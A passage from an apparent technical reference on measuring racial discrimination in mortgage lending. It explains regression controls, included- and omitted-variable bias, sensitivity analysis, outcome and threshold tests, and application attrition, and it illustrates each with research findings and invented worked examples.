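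Other critics named missing factors, and according to American Banker's *Boston Fed's Bias Study Was Deeply Flawed*, adding four of them cut the excess in the minority denial rate from 60 percent to 23 percent. Two of the four, the loan amount and whether there was a cosigner, are facts about the application. The other two, whether the applicant's credit history met the lender's guidelines and whether the lender could verify the information, record the lender's own judgement. If that judgement was biased, adjusting for it removes some of the discrimination from the estimate, an error called included-variable bias.

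Three years after the original study, Browne replied in *Mortgage Lending in Boston?* that race still affected an applicant's chances after the analysis accounted for the concerns of some of the strongest critics. The reply did not end the dispute, because Browne was one of the original researchers and Day and Liebowitz later published the opposite conclusion. The 8-point figure is uncertain, but the method has held up better. Researchers ask lenders which facts they rely on, collect those facts, and measure how much of the gap is left.

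### What nine million applications added

Bhutta and colleagues were able to do something similar for the whole country because HMDA added new fields in 2018. The final version of their work appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025. The table shows how much higher each group's denial rate was than White applicants', in percentage points.

| Adjustment | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
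| None | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Software's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Also credit score, debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios, income, loan amount, co-applicant, place and month, and lender | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

For the last row, the economists compared applicants with similar finances. They sorted most applicants' credit scores into bands of 10 points and debt-to-income ratios into bands of one percentage point, then combined these with bands for the loan-to-value ratio. They also allowed each factor to matter differently for purchases and refinancing and for each loan programme.

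The residual gap of 2 points is much smaller than the 8 points in the Boston study. Because both studies adjusted for detailed underwriting information, Bhutta and colleagues attribute the drop to better compliance with the law. That is plausible, but the Boston study also covered only one metropolitan area, combined Black and Hispanic applicants, and dates from a time when people made nearly all underwriting decisions.

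The newer sample also excludes applications that the borrower withdrew or never completed, so it would miss a lender that let minority applicants' paperwork lapse. A second exclusion covers applications that did not go through one of the three main government-backed underwriting systems. With these applications included, the raw Black-White gap was nearly 12 points. The economists compared the adjusted gaps with and without them and found the gaps similar.

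### Two checks for factors the records omit

Bhutta and colleagues could not measure cash reserves and other facts missing from the records, so they looked for traces of them.

One check uses the underwriting software, which receives information about each applicant that HMDA records lack, such as reserves, but does not receive race or neighbourhood. The economists took its recommendation as the outcome and adjusted for everything in the records. Black applicants were still 1.5 points less likely than similar White applicants to get a favourable recommendation. Because the software did not use race, the difference must have come from its other inputs. The gap was widest at low credit scores, as was lenders' own residual gap.

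Subtracting the 1.5 points from the residual gap of 2 would be a mistake, because the 2 points already account for the software's recommendation. The check shows that Black and White applicants with the same records differ in other ways that are relevant to risk, and lenders may give those differences more weight than the software does. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, the difference in recommendations was close to zero, so the check gives little reason to think missing factors explain their gaps.

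This reasoning assumes that loan officers document all applicants' finances with equal care. If they documented White applicants' savings more carefully, a difference in the help applicants received would look like a difference in risk. The reasoning also assumes that the software has no information about race. An AI agent that reads an applicant's letters and bank statements sees names, addresses and places of worship, which can indicate race, so analysts could not use its recommendations in the same way.

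The other check compares lenders. Suppose Lender F requires three months' cash reserves, which 6 percent of White applicants and 10 percent of Black applicants who otherwise qualify don't have. Lender G has no such rule. Of every hundred such applicants in each group, Lender F will deny 6 more White applicants and 10 more Black applicants than Lender G, which gives it a residual gap of 4 percentage points. If missing factors like this cause the gaps, lenders that are stricter with White applicants should have larger gaps.

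Bhutta and colleagues tested this at the 100 largest lenders. They measured each lender's strictness by how often it denied White applicants compared with other lenders, after adjusting for the recorded factors. The correlation between strictness and the Black-White residual gap was 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match. The gap averaged 0.7 points in the least strict third of lenders and 3.8 points in the strictest third.

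This interpretation rests on two assumptions, and the economists tested both. The first is that strictness reflects a lender's policy, not a riskier set of applicants. Applicants to strict lenders had slightly higher credit scores, and the software rated them no worse than expected from their records. The second is that lenders that are strict with the average White applicant are also strict with the kind of applicant who is more often Black. When the economists remeasured strictness among White applicants with lower incomes and scores, and then among Black applicants, the lenders' rankings hardly changed. Strict lenders' loans also went bad less often, as expected if their extra requirements screened out some risk.

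These tests do not rule out disparate treatment as the reason stricter lenders have larger gaps. A lender with more requirements gives its underwriters more occasions to grant exceptions, and if they grant them more freely to White applicants, stricter lenders will still have larger gaps. The check therefore supports the economists' conclusion that missing factors explain part of the 2 points, but it cannot establish how large that part is. A reserve requirement that explains a gap may also raise a question of disparate impact.

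The economists also checked whether gaps were larger where prejudice might have more influence. They found no sign that lenders in less competitive markets had larger gaps. Gaps were somewhat larger in places where people made more racist internet searches, but so were the differences in the software's recommendations, which suggests that applicants' circumstances explain the pattern. The Black-White gap was almost twice as large at online lenders as elsewhere, even though applicants there have less contact with staff.

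### Comparing prices where the lender carries little risk

An analyst can look for decisions in which risk should not matter, instead of measuring every factor that affects it. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019) summarises research in which Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace did this for interest rates. When Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy a loan, they guarantee the lender against default and charge a fee, which they set from a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. The lender pays the same fee for two borrowers in the same cell of the grid, and the guarantee covers both, so default risk should not explain any difference in their interest rates.

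Within the cells, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more on loans to buy a home and 3.6 more on refinancing. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 7.9 basis points cost about $237 a year on a $300,000 loan. Bartlett and his co-authors estimate the total extra interest at $765 million a year. The gap on purchase loans was smaller at online lenders, at 5.3 basis points.

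The grid removes default risk from the comparison but not other differences, such as whether borrowers pay discount points for a lower rate. Suppose a lender offers everyone a $300,000 loan at 6.5 percent, or at 6.25 percent for an extra $3,000 at closing. If 40 percent of White borrowers and 20 percent of minority borrowers take the second option, their average rates will be 6.40 and 6.45 percent, a gap of 5 basis points between groups that had identical offers. Discount points are the omitted factor, and the earlier formula for the bias gives the same gap, 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 percentage points.

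Bhutta and Hizmo used loans backed by the Federal Housing Administration to argue in 2021 that borrowers' choices of rates and points could explain the gaps. David Zhang and Paul Willen argued that these choices do not fully explain them, because lenders offered minority borrowers worse menus of rates and points. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, by the OCC economists Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), describes both arguments. Comparing only borrowers who paid no points doesn't resolve the problem, since two such borrowers may still have chosen from different menus.

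More recent price gaps are small on either view. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo found that in 2018 and 2019, Black borrowers paid 1 basis point more in interest than similar White borrowers, and $40 more in fees on a $200,000 loan. Hispanic borrowers paid 2 basis points and $80 more. To settle the argument about menus, a regulator would also need the offers that borrowers turned down, which HMDA records do not include.

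Bartlett and his co-authors also applied their reasoning to rejections. They found that lenders who met applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6 percent more often than comparable White applicants, while online lenders showed no difference. The guarantee is a weaker basis for this comparison because a lender may fear that Fannie Mae will make it take back a loan that broke the rules, which gives it reasons to check more than the grid. Bhutta and colleagues object that these estimates did not adjust for applicants' credit scores. In later data that included the scores, they found the opposite pattern, with larger gaps at online lenders.

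### Why a poor fit does not discredit a gap

Some critics of HMDA analysis make a more general argument, that even a model with many controls leaves most lending decisions unexplained, so its estimate of the racial gap is untrustworthy. In *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending*, Chernin, Oka and Oswald (2025) analysed public records for 2024 from ten large lenders, picked at random from the 168 with at least 10,000 records. They reported an R-squared, the share of the variation in decisions that a model accounts for, of at most 56 percent at any of the ten. They also cite an R-squared of about 40 percent from Bhutta and colleagues' fullest model.

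The three authors work for Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that provides economic analysis for litigation, and they wrote the article for litigators. That is a reason to check their argument, half of which holds up. They are right that HMDA data omit relevant facts, including bankruptcies and how promptly an applicant answered requests, and that an examiner should read loan files before concluding that a lender discriminated. They also show that applicants differ from lender to lender. At all ten lenders, a larger share of Black than White applicants had debts of at least half their income, but the size of the difference varied, so adjusting for debts changed some lenders' gaps far more than others.

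The argument's weak step is inferring a biased gap from a low R-squared. Suppose the earlier lender, which denies 60 percent of applicants with a bankruptcy and 5 percent of the rest, has equal numbers of minority and White applicants. An analyst who knows about the bankruptcies will correctly estimate that race had no effect, yet the model's R-squared will be only 33 percent. The other 67 percent is variation among people with the same bankruptcy history, caused by low appraisals, lost documents and other problems that affect individual applications. As long as these problems are equally common in both groups, they make the estimated gap less precise but leave it right on average.

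A model can also fit well and still show a false gap. Suppose 40 percent of each group have debts above another lender's limit. The lender denies all of them, and the records show their debts. It also denies anyone with an unpaid tax bill, which the records don't show. Among applicants within the debt limit, 1 percent of White applicants and 5 percent of minority applicants have an unpaid tax bill. The model's R-squared is about 93 percent, but it estimates a gap of 2.4 points that comes entirely from the missing tax information, not from differential treatment.

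| | R-squared | True effect of race | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy recorded | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| Tax bills missing | 93% | 0 | 2.4 points |

Unexplained variation biases a gap only if it is correlated with group membership. A low R-squared leaves more room for a strong missing factor, so it is a reason to look for one. But a critic still has to name the factor and give some evidence that it differs between similar applicants from the two groups.

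Even an unbiased estimate of the gap may not be enough for a court. Chernin and colleagues cite an August 2025 ruling in which a federal court refused to let borrowers sue Wells Fargo as a class. The court found that the borrowers had focused on the disparity in denial rates without class-wide evidence that the bank had caused it.

### How strong would the missing factor have to be?

An analyst can never list everything the records omit, but can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a missing factor would have to be to change the conclusion. Cinelli and Hazlett describe a version that uses only the figures in an ordinary regression table.

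They measure the missing factor's strength on two scales. *R*²(denial) is the share of the remaining variation in denials that the factor would account for, after the recorded factors and group membership have done their part. *R*²(group) is the share of the remaining variation in group membership that it would account for. On these scales, the bias is:

Bias = standard error × √[ *df* × *R*²(denial) × *R*²(group) / (1 − *R*²(group)) ]

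Here *df* is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of applications minus the number of controls. The formula restates the earlier product of impact and imbalance in units that do not depend on how one measures the factor. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, but *df* rises to match, so a larger sample does not reduce the bias.

The robustness value summarises the result in one number. It is the strength that a factor would need on both scales at once to reduce the estimated gap to zero. To calculate it, divide the gap by its standard error, divide the result by √*df* to get *f*, and then:

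Robustness value = ½ × [ √(*f*⁴ + 4*f*²) − *f*² ]

Suppose that adjusting for the recorded factors reduces Lender C's gap from 6 points to 4, with a standard error of 1.8 points and 1,990 degrees of freedom. Then *f* is 0.050 and the robustness value is 4.9 percent. A missing factor that accounts for less than 4.9 percent of the remaining variation in both denials and group membership could not reduce the remaining gap to zero.

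Many real factors explain much of the variation in denials but little of the variation in group membership, or the reverse, and for those the analyst has to go back to the full formula. If recent bankruptcies were as common and as damaging at Lender C as in the first example, even among people with similar records, they would account for about 29 percent of the variation in denials and 2.5 percent of the variation in group membership. The bias would be 1.8 × √(1,990 × 0.29 × 0.025 / 0.975), or about 6.9 points, which is more than the whole gap. With the smaller differences that remained among people with equal credit scores, the bias would be 0.6 points, and most of the gap would remain.

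Cinelli and Hazlett also propose an extreme case, in which the missing factor explains all the variation in decisions that the model does not. At Lender C, such a factor would need to explain only 0.25 percent of the variation in group membership to erase the gap. Few estimates look secure by that standard, but it shows that a strong enough factor could erase the gap even if it differed only slightly between groups.

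Lewis-Faupel and Tenev applied these methods to 4.1 million applications for standard home-purchase loans. Adjusted for credit score and the two ratios, the denial rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for White applicants. The robustness value was 2.9 percent. Percentages on these scales are hard to judge without a benchmark, so they compared the missing factor with credit score. A factor that added as much as credit score does to the prediction of both denial and race would not erase the gap, but one twice as strong would. The gap in interest rates between Black and White borrowers was much less robust. Its robustness value was 0.06 percent, and a factor as strong as credit score would easily erase it.

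The benchmark applies to all the missing factors together. It is hard to think of a single one that matters twice as much as a credit score, but reserves, job history, bankruptcies and poor documentation might together matter about that much. The result is also consistent with Bhutta and colleagues' conclusion, since missing factors can explain part of a gap without being strong enough to explain all of it. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that analysts using methods of this kind usually have to judge for themselves how large a bias is plausible.

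The calculation changes when everyone at a lender receives the same treatment. An analyst might compare lenders that use an AI agent with lenders that don't, to learn whether the agent widens gaps. The missing factor would then be a difference between the lenders, such as stricter rules at those that bought the agent. Data from 40 lenders with 250 applications each would also contain far less independent information than 10,000 separate decisions. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) extends the robustness value to comparisons between whole groups.

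Sensitivity analysis also helps the regulator request specific data. A lender that attributes its gap to bankruptcies can count them in a random sample of its files, separately for each group and within bands of credit score, and report how often it denied applicants who had one. From these figures, the regulator can work out the impact of a bankruptcy on denials and the imbalance in bankruptcies between groups, then multiply the two to see how much of the gap bankruptcies explain.

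## Choose comparisons that do not hide discrimination

Adjusting for more information about applicants does not always make a comparison fairer, because some facts in a lender's records result from the lender's own conduct. An analyst who adjusts for those facts can remove discrimination from the estimate without noticing.

### Did the applicant choose the product?

Suppose a lender offers two mortgages. The strict one has a lower interest rate, and the lender denies half of the people who apply for it. It denies only 10 percent of applicants for the easy one. Groups A and B have similar finances, and each sends 100 applicants:

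| | Strict product | Easy product | Both products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A denied | 40 of 80 (50%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
| Group B denied | 10 of 20 (50%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

The raw gap is 24 percentage points, but there is no gap within either product. The gap can even reverse within products. If the lender denied group A only 48 percent of the time on the strict product and 8 percent on the easy one, group A would be denied less often than group B on both, yet still be denied 40 percent of the time overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and one cannot tell from the arithmetic alone which comparison to believe.

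The table would be the same whether group A's applicants chose their product or were steered to it. If they wanted the lower rate and accepted the risk of denial, the lender treated the groups alike, and adjusting for the product is right. If loan officers steered group A to the strict product and group B to the easy one, the lender discriminated through that steering, and adjusting for the product hides all of the discrimination.

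Steering may also explain only part of the gap. Suppose that without steering, 50 of group A's applicants would have chosen the strict product. The lender would then have denied 30 percent of the group, so steering accounts for 12 points of the gap and choice for the other 12. Neither the raw gap of 24 points nor the adjusted gap of zero correctly measures the effect of steering.

The Federal Reserve's screen separated loan types before comparing applicants. If these two products were an ordinary loan and a government-backed one, the lender would pass the screen whether or not it had steered anyone. To detect steering, the analyst has to treat the product as an outcome and check whether a larger share of group A ended up with the strict one, among people who could have applied for either. HMDA records show the type of loan but not who suggested it. According to Bhutta and colleagues, a loan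 officer or an online algorithm recommends a loan programme at the first contact, before there is an application to report.

### Match the controls to the legal question

Controlling for any factor that results from discrimination or serves as a means of it can cause included-variable bias, the error that some critics of the Boston study may have made. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) illustrate this bias in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* with the 1971 Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school diploma for promotion, a rule that excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. The Court held the rule illegal regardless of the company's motive.

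Suppose that 70 percent of White employees and 30 percent of Black employees had a diploma, and that the company promoted half of the diploma holders in each group and nobody else. It would promote 35 percent of White employees and 15 percent of Black employees, but the rates would be equal among employees with diplomas. An analyst who adjusted for the diploma would correctly find that the company applied its rule evenly, but the case was about whether the company should have required a diploma.

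The right controls therefore depend on the question:

| Fact in the record | Disparate treatment: did the lender apply its rules evenly? | Disparate impact: is the rule justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Adjust | Adjust only as far as it predicts default |
| Loan below the lender's minimum size | Adjust | Do not adjust, because this is the rule in question |
| Product | Adjust if the applicant chose it | Adjust if the applicant chose it and its rules are not in question |
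| Neighbourhood | Do not adjust if it may be a stand-in for race | Adjust only as far as it predicts default |
| Underwriter's opinion of the paperwork | Do not adjust | Do not adjust |

Adjusting for neighbourhood can hide even intentional discrimination. Jung and colleagues note that an analysis of redlining that adjusted for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, because neighbourhood was the means of discriminating.

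Automated lenders make the problem worse. If a model does not use race and always gives the same answer to the same inputs, an analyst who adjusts for every input will find no gap between racial groups. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) that this result is correct but uninformative, because the model may still systematically overestimate one group's risk.

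In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff must first show that a policy disproportionately harms one group. The defendant must then justify the policy, but the plaintiff can still win by proposing a workable alternative that does less harm. Which justifications are allowed determines what an analyst may adjust for. Coots and colleagues write that courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification in lending. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, interpret regulators' guidance as also allowing justifications based on cost and profitability.

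The housing department proposed in January 2026 to rescind its disparate-impact rule, but the rule was still in force in mid-June, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Marketing AI Is Where The Fair-Housing Bodies Are Buried* (2026).

### Compare people who pose the same risk

Jung and colleagues propose a test for disparate impact called risk-adjusted regression. The analyst first uses all the available information to estimate each applicant's risk of default, then compares decisions on applicants from different groups who have the same estimated risk, without adjusting for anything else. Each fact about an applicant therefore affects the comparison only to the extent that it predicts default. Finally, the analyst tests how much errors in the risk estimates could change the result.

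Consider the rule from the beginning of this reference under which a lender refuses every loan below $150,000. Among applicants with an estimated default risk of 3 percent, suppose that 30 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of White applicants want a smaller loan than that. The lender denies all of them and 10 percent of the rest. The denial rates are:

Black: 0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 10% = 37%

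White: 0.15 × 100% + 0.85 × 10% = 23.5%

Adjusting for loan size gives a gap of zero, which correctly indicates no disparate treatment. Adjusting for risk alone gives a gap of 13.5 points, which is the harm the lender has to justify. The lender may reply that small loans cost almost as much to process as large ones and earn less. If that reason is legally valid, the analyst should compare applicants by expected profit instead of default risk. Adding loan size as a separate control would remove the rule's entire effect from the measured gap, including any part that the cost does not justify.

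The risk estimate should include race and sex, even though lenders are not allowed to use them. If women default less often than men with the same records, a model without sex will overestimate women's risk and make harsh treatment of them look justified.

Jung and colleagues tried the method on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44 percent of the White people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people. The table compares the odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic pedestrians with the odds for White pedestrians. The odds are the chance of being frisked divided by the chance of not being frisked.

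| Adjustment | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 1.7 times | About 1.7 times |
| Everything officers recorded before the frisk | About 1.2 times | About 1.2 times |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | 2.0 times | 1.9 times |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |

Adjusting for everything made the disparity look small because officers' records included reasons such as "furtive movements", which officers cited more often for minority pedestrians but which predicted weapons poorly. Adjusting for risk made the disparity larger than the raw one, because the White people officers stopped were more likely to be armed than the minority pedestrians they stopped. The disparity remained when the researchers allowed for an unrecorded factor that tripled the odds of both a frisk and a weapon.

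The method can still give an ambiguous result. Officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people among low-risk pedestrians, but less often among high-risk pedestrians. Any single figure for that comparison depends on how many people are at each level of risk. An analyst should therefore plot decisions against risk for each group before reporting an average.

Police find out at once whether a frisk produced a weapon, but a mortgage can take years to default. HMDA records do not show what happens to a loan after the lender makes it, so a regulator that wanted to run this test would have to link each application to later payment records.

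### Use loan performance to look for a stricter bar

The economist Gary Becker proposed judging decisions by their results. If a lender holds minority applicants to a stricter standard, the minority borrowers who only just qualify should default less often than the White borrowers who only just qualify. Economists call these borrowers marginal. The test is attractive because the analyst does not need to know everything the lender knew.

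Records of loans do not identify the marginal borrowers, however, and comparing all approved borrowers can give the wrong answer. Suppose that 100 applicants from each group have these risks of default:

| Risk of default | White applicants | Minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 30 |
| 5% | 10 | 50 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 |

A fair lender approves everyone with a risk of up to 10 percent. A discriminatory lender does the same for White applicants but approves minority applicants only up to 5 percent. Their loans perform as follows:

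| | White average | Minority average | White marginal | Minority marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair lender | 2.3% | 4.8% | 10% | 10% |
| Discriminatory lender | 2.3% | 3.5% | 10% | 5% |

One of the two lenders was twice as strict with minority applicants, but minority borrowers default more often on average at both. Comparing average default rates would wrongly suggest that both lenders had been lenient with minority applicants. The averages mislead because they include many borrowers who were never close to being rejected, a problem called inframarginality.

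Average repayment rates can also suggest a double standard where there is none. In an example from *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024), a lender approves everyone who is at least 50 percent likely to repay. In one group, 71 percent of borrowers repay, and in the other, 64 percent do. The lender applied the same standard to both groups, but the averages make it look stricter with the first.

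Bhutta and colleagues point out that default is a poor guide to a mortgage lender's profit, because the government guarantees many loans and racial groups differ in how quickly they pay loans off early.

An analyst can compare profits across groups when loan prices vary with risk. If a lender prices risk accurately and wants the same expected return from everyone, loans to each group should be about equally profitable, even if one group defaults more. Higher profits from one group suggest that the lender is overcharging that group.

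Coots and colleagues applied this test to 79,251 personal loans that an online platform funded in 2019. The yearly return was 7.7 percent on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3 and 8.8 percent on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The return was 8.3 percent for men and 9.1 percent for women. Black borrowers and men therefore received relatively favourable prices.

The researchers traced the differences in returns partly to errors in predicted risk. The platform withheld its own risk score, so they trained a model on the same inputs, and it underestimated Black borrowers' risk and overestimated women's. Adding race and sex to the inputs would correct the errors but would break the law. The differences might have had an innocent explanation if the platform disliked risk and accepted lower returns from safer borrowers, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups,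 and the platform had set higher target returns for them.

A regression that adjusted for all the platform's inputs would have missed this. But the profit test covers only people who got loans, so it cannot show whether the platform turned away the wrong applicants.

### Estimate where the bar is

One way around inframarginality is the threshold test, which Simoiu and colleagues introduced in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) and used on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. For lending, the analyst would assume a general shape for the distribution of risk in each group, then find the distributions and approval bars that best reproduce both the approval and default rates. The test estimates each group's approval bar directly, but the answer depends partly on the assumed shape. Jung and colleagues add that the test takes considerable statistical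 skill.

Gaebler and Goel's test is much simpler. They conclude that a group faces a stricter bar only if its members get loans less often and those who do get loans repay more often. They prove that this conclusion is correct if one group's share of applicants rises or falls steadily as the chance of repayment increases. They find that this condition approximately holds in data from lending, law schools, bail and policing.

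The condition can fail when a lender can predict repayment more accurately for one group than for the other. In one example, a lender applies the same bar to both groups and approves 50 percent of the first and 38 percent of the second. Approved borrowers repay at rates of 62 and 67 percent, respectively, so the test wrongly indicates discrimination against the second group. *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* argues that such unequal accuracy is itself a serious barrier to credit.

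With mortgages, a more common problem is that the test is inconclusive. The discriminatory lender above approves fewer minority applicants, but those it approves default more often than White borrowers, so the approval rates suggest discrimination against minority applicants while the default rates suggest the opposite. This will happen often where minority applicants have weaker finances on average. A positive result is useful evidence of discrimination, but a regulator should not clear a lender because the test did not find any.

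Another line of research tries to measure the marginal cases directly. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) cites work by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, by Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, and by Hull. The main obstacle is working out who was marginal. The results are also hard to interpret, because equal default rates at the margin are the right standard only if the lender cares about default alone. If a fair lender also considers processing costs, and these differ between the groups, its marginal borrowers in each group may default at different rates.

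Even a perfect marginal test would miss statistical discrimination, which means using group membership to predict risk. Suppose a lender denies anyone with a default risk above 7 percent. A White applicant and a Black applicant have identical files, but the lender knows that White borrowers with such files default 6 percent of the time and Black borrowers 8 percent, so it approves only the White applicant. That is illegal disparate treatment, but the test would miss it because the lender uses the same 7 percent cutoff for both groups, so its marginal borrowers default at the same rate. Hull's *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* therefore defines the bias that these tests detect as a departure from accurate statistical discrimination.

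### Rejected applicants have no repayment record

All these methods lack data on whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose a lender denies 20 percent of a group's applicants, and 3 percent of those it approves default. If the lender had approved everyone, the group's default rate could have been anywhere from 2.4 percent (if none of the rejected applicants defaulted) to 22.4 percent (if all of them did).

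Analysts usually fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that rejected applicants would have performed like approved ones with similar records. That assumption fails if the lender knew something that the records omit, and the estimate of risk then also suffers from omitted-variable bias. Suppose the lender approves people with ample savings, of whom 4 percent default, and rejects people with little savings, of whom 9 percent would have defaulted. If savings are not in the data, a model trained on the approved loans will give everyone a risk of 4 percent. Any extra denials of minority applicants with little savings will then look unjustified.

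Arnold and colleagues found a way to estimate the missing outcomes in New York bail cases. Judges there try to release most defendants while limiting the risk that they miss court or commit another crime. Because courts assign judges almost at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants and can be compared. Suppose that judges release 70, 80 and 90 percent of White defendants, and that 14, 16 and 18 percent of those released, respectively, miss court or commit another crime. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 20 percent, the estimated average risk for all White defendants.

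Once the analyst knows the average risk, the outcomes for any one judge can be worked out from that judge's figures. In this invented example, the same method has given an average risk of 25 percent for Black defendants:

| One judge's cases | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 80% | 70% |
| Misconduct among those released | 16% | 18% |
| Average risk for the whole group | 20% | 25% |
| Release rate for people who would not misbehave | 84% | 77% |
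| Release rate for people who would | 64% | 50% |

For example, the judge releases 80 of every 100 White defendants, and 67 of those 80 (84 percent) cause no trouble. If all 100 had been released, 80 would have caused no trouble, so the judge released 67 of the 80 harmless defendants, which is also 84 percent. If the two groups are the same size, the gap in release rates between defendants who would behave the same way averages 8.8 points, compared with a raw gap of 10.

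In the real data, judges released White defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. By the researchers' most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of that gap remained when comparing defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Also adjusting for criminal history, type of crime and similar facts reduced the remaining gap by another 0.7 points, which the researchers attribute to included-variable bias.

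In *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, a later version of their work, Jung and colleagues object to this measure because it compares people by what they would eventually do, which no decision-maker can know. A judge who applies the same threshold to everyone's predicted risk may still release different shares of the harmless people in two groups, so the problem of inframarginality returns. They prefer to compare people by the risk that was predictable at the time of the decision.

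The method also needs cases to be assigned to decision-makers at random, but mortgage applicants choose their lenders. It might work inside a large lender that assigns files to underwriters in rotation, if some of them approve nearly everyone. A lender that uses one automated system for every file has no such variation between decision-makers. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Dobbie, Arnold and Hull (2021) could test algorithms on the New York cases only because the human judges who decided those cases varied in this way. They found that both a complex and a simple algorithm discriminated against Black defendants, although neither had race in its training data.

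### Count the people who leave before a decision

A redlining screen looks for neighbourhoods from which a lender receives too few applications, but a lender can also lose people after they make contact. Suppose 100 White and 100 minority enquirers contact a lender, which would approve 80 from each group if everyone applied. A loan officer encourages all the White enquirers but talks 30 of the minority enquirers out of applying, half of whom would have qualified. The lender then denies 20 of 100 White applicants (20 percent) and 5 of 70 minority applicants (7 percent). These denial rates make the lender look generous to minority applicants, but it has made 15 fewer loans to them than to White applicants. A lender that encourages people to apply even if they may not qualify will have the opposite problem, because its openness will raise its denial rate.

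The evidence on discouragement is mixed. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev describe an experiment by Hanson, Hawley and colleagues in which mortgage lenders were less likely to answer an enquiry from someone whose name suggested they were Black. Bhutta and colleagues used a national database of mortgages to look for a difference in who gave up before applying, and found no clear evidence of one. Both results could be true if people whom one lender ignores contact another.

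Applicants also choose whether to apply and how much to borrow. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev found that many had debt-to-income ratios just below 50 percent, the level above which denials become much more common. Some people probably borrow less to stay under the limit, and others do not apply. Giving some applicants better advice about the limit than others would therefore distort the recorded ratios.

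More people leave after applying. Some never complete the paperwork, some withdraw, and some turn down the loan they are offered. Here are the results of 100 applications from each group at an invented lender:

| Result | White | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Left incomplete | 2 | 6 |
| Withdrawn | 8 | 18 |
| Denied | 10 | 9 |
| Approved, but applicant declined | 2 | 4 |
| Loan made | 78 | 63 |

Of the applications it decided, the lender denied 11.1 percent of those from White applicants and 11.8 percent of those from minority applicants. A screen based on denials would pass this lender, although minority applicants were 15 percentage points less likely to end up with a loan. An analyst should therefore compare the groups separately on each way an application can end, and then on the share of applicants who got no loan.

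Meehan and Park (2025), in *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, did this for more than 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024. They adjusted for characteristics of the applicant, loan, lender and neighbourhood. Compared with White applicants, Black applicants were:

- 41 percent more likely to leave an application incomplete
- 13 percent more likely to withdraw
- 78 percent more likely to be denied
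- 25 percent more likely to turn down an approved loan

Over the whole process, Black applicants had 61 percent higher odds of ending up without a loan. Hispanic applicants and people who did not report their race also faced higher risks.

These gaps do not measure discrimination. If 8 percent of White applicants are denied, 78 percent higher odds would mean that about 13 percent of similar Black applicants are denied, a gap of about 5 points. Bhutta and colleagues found a gap of only 2 points after accounting for credit scores, so much of the larger gap probably reflects applicants' finances. But adjusting for lender and neighbourhood could hide some discrimination if minority borrowers are steered to stricter lenders or if lenders avoid the neighbourhoods where those borrowers live.

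Withdrawn and incomplete applications are harder to interpret than denials. A borrower may withdraw because another lender offered a better rate, or because nobody returned her calls. Meehan and Park found that Black applicants were more likely to withdraw from small lenders, which they suggest may reflect differences in capacity and customer service. Bhutta and colleagues cite research by Frame and others in which minority applicants were more likely to complete their applications when they had a minority loan officer. This suggests that some applications are left incomplete because of the help applicants receive, and an AI agent could also give that help unevenly.

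## Confirm or clear a flagged lender by reading its files

A lender's loan files sometimes show whether it helped one applicant more than another, which HMDA records cannot show. After a screen flags a lender, examiners ask for its written policies and a sample of files, build a statistical model of its decisions, and read the applications whose outcomes the model doesn't explain. The lender can then explain anything that still looks suspicious. As Calem and Longhofer explain, a bank regulator that finds specific and credible evidence of discrimination must by law refer the lender to the Justice Department, which can investigate further and sue.

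### Model one lender's decisions

Critics of the Boston study objected that it pooled lenders with different rules. An examination avoids this problem because it covers one lender, and usually one product in one market. Examiners read the lender's policies, interview its loan officers and collect the factors it claims to consider. They also try several definitions of each factor, because a lender may not follow its own written rules. Sometimes the policies alone are grounds for a referral, as they probably would have been if a bank said it considered marital status.

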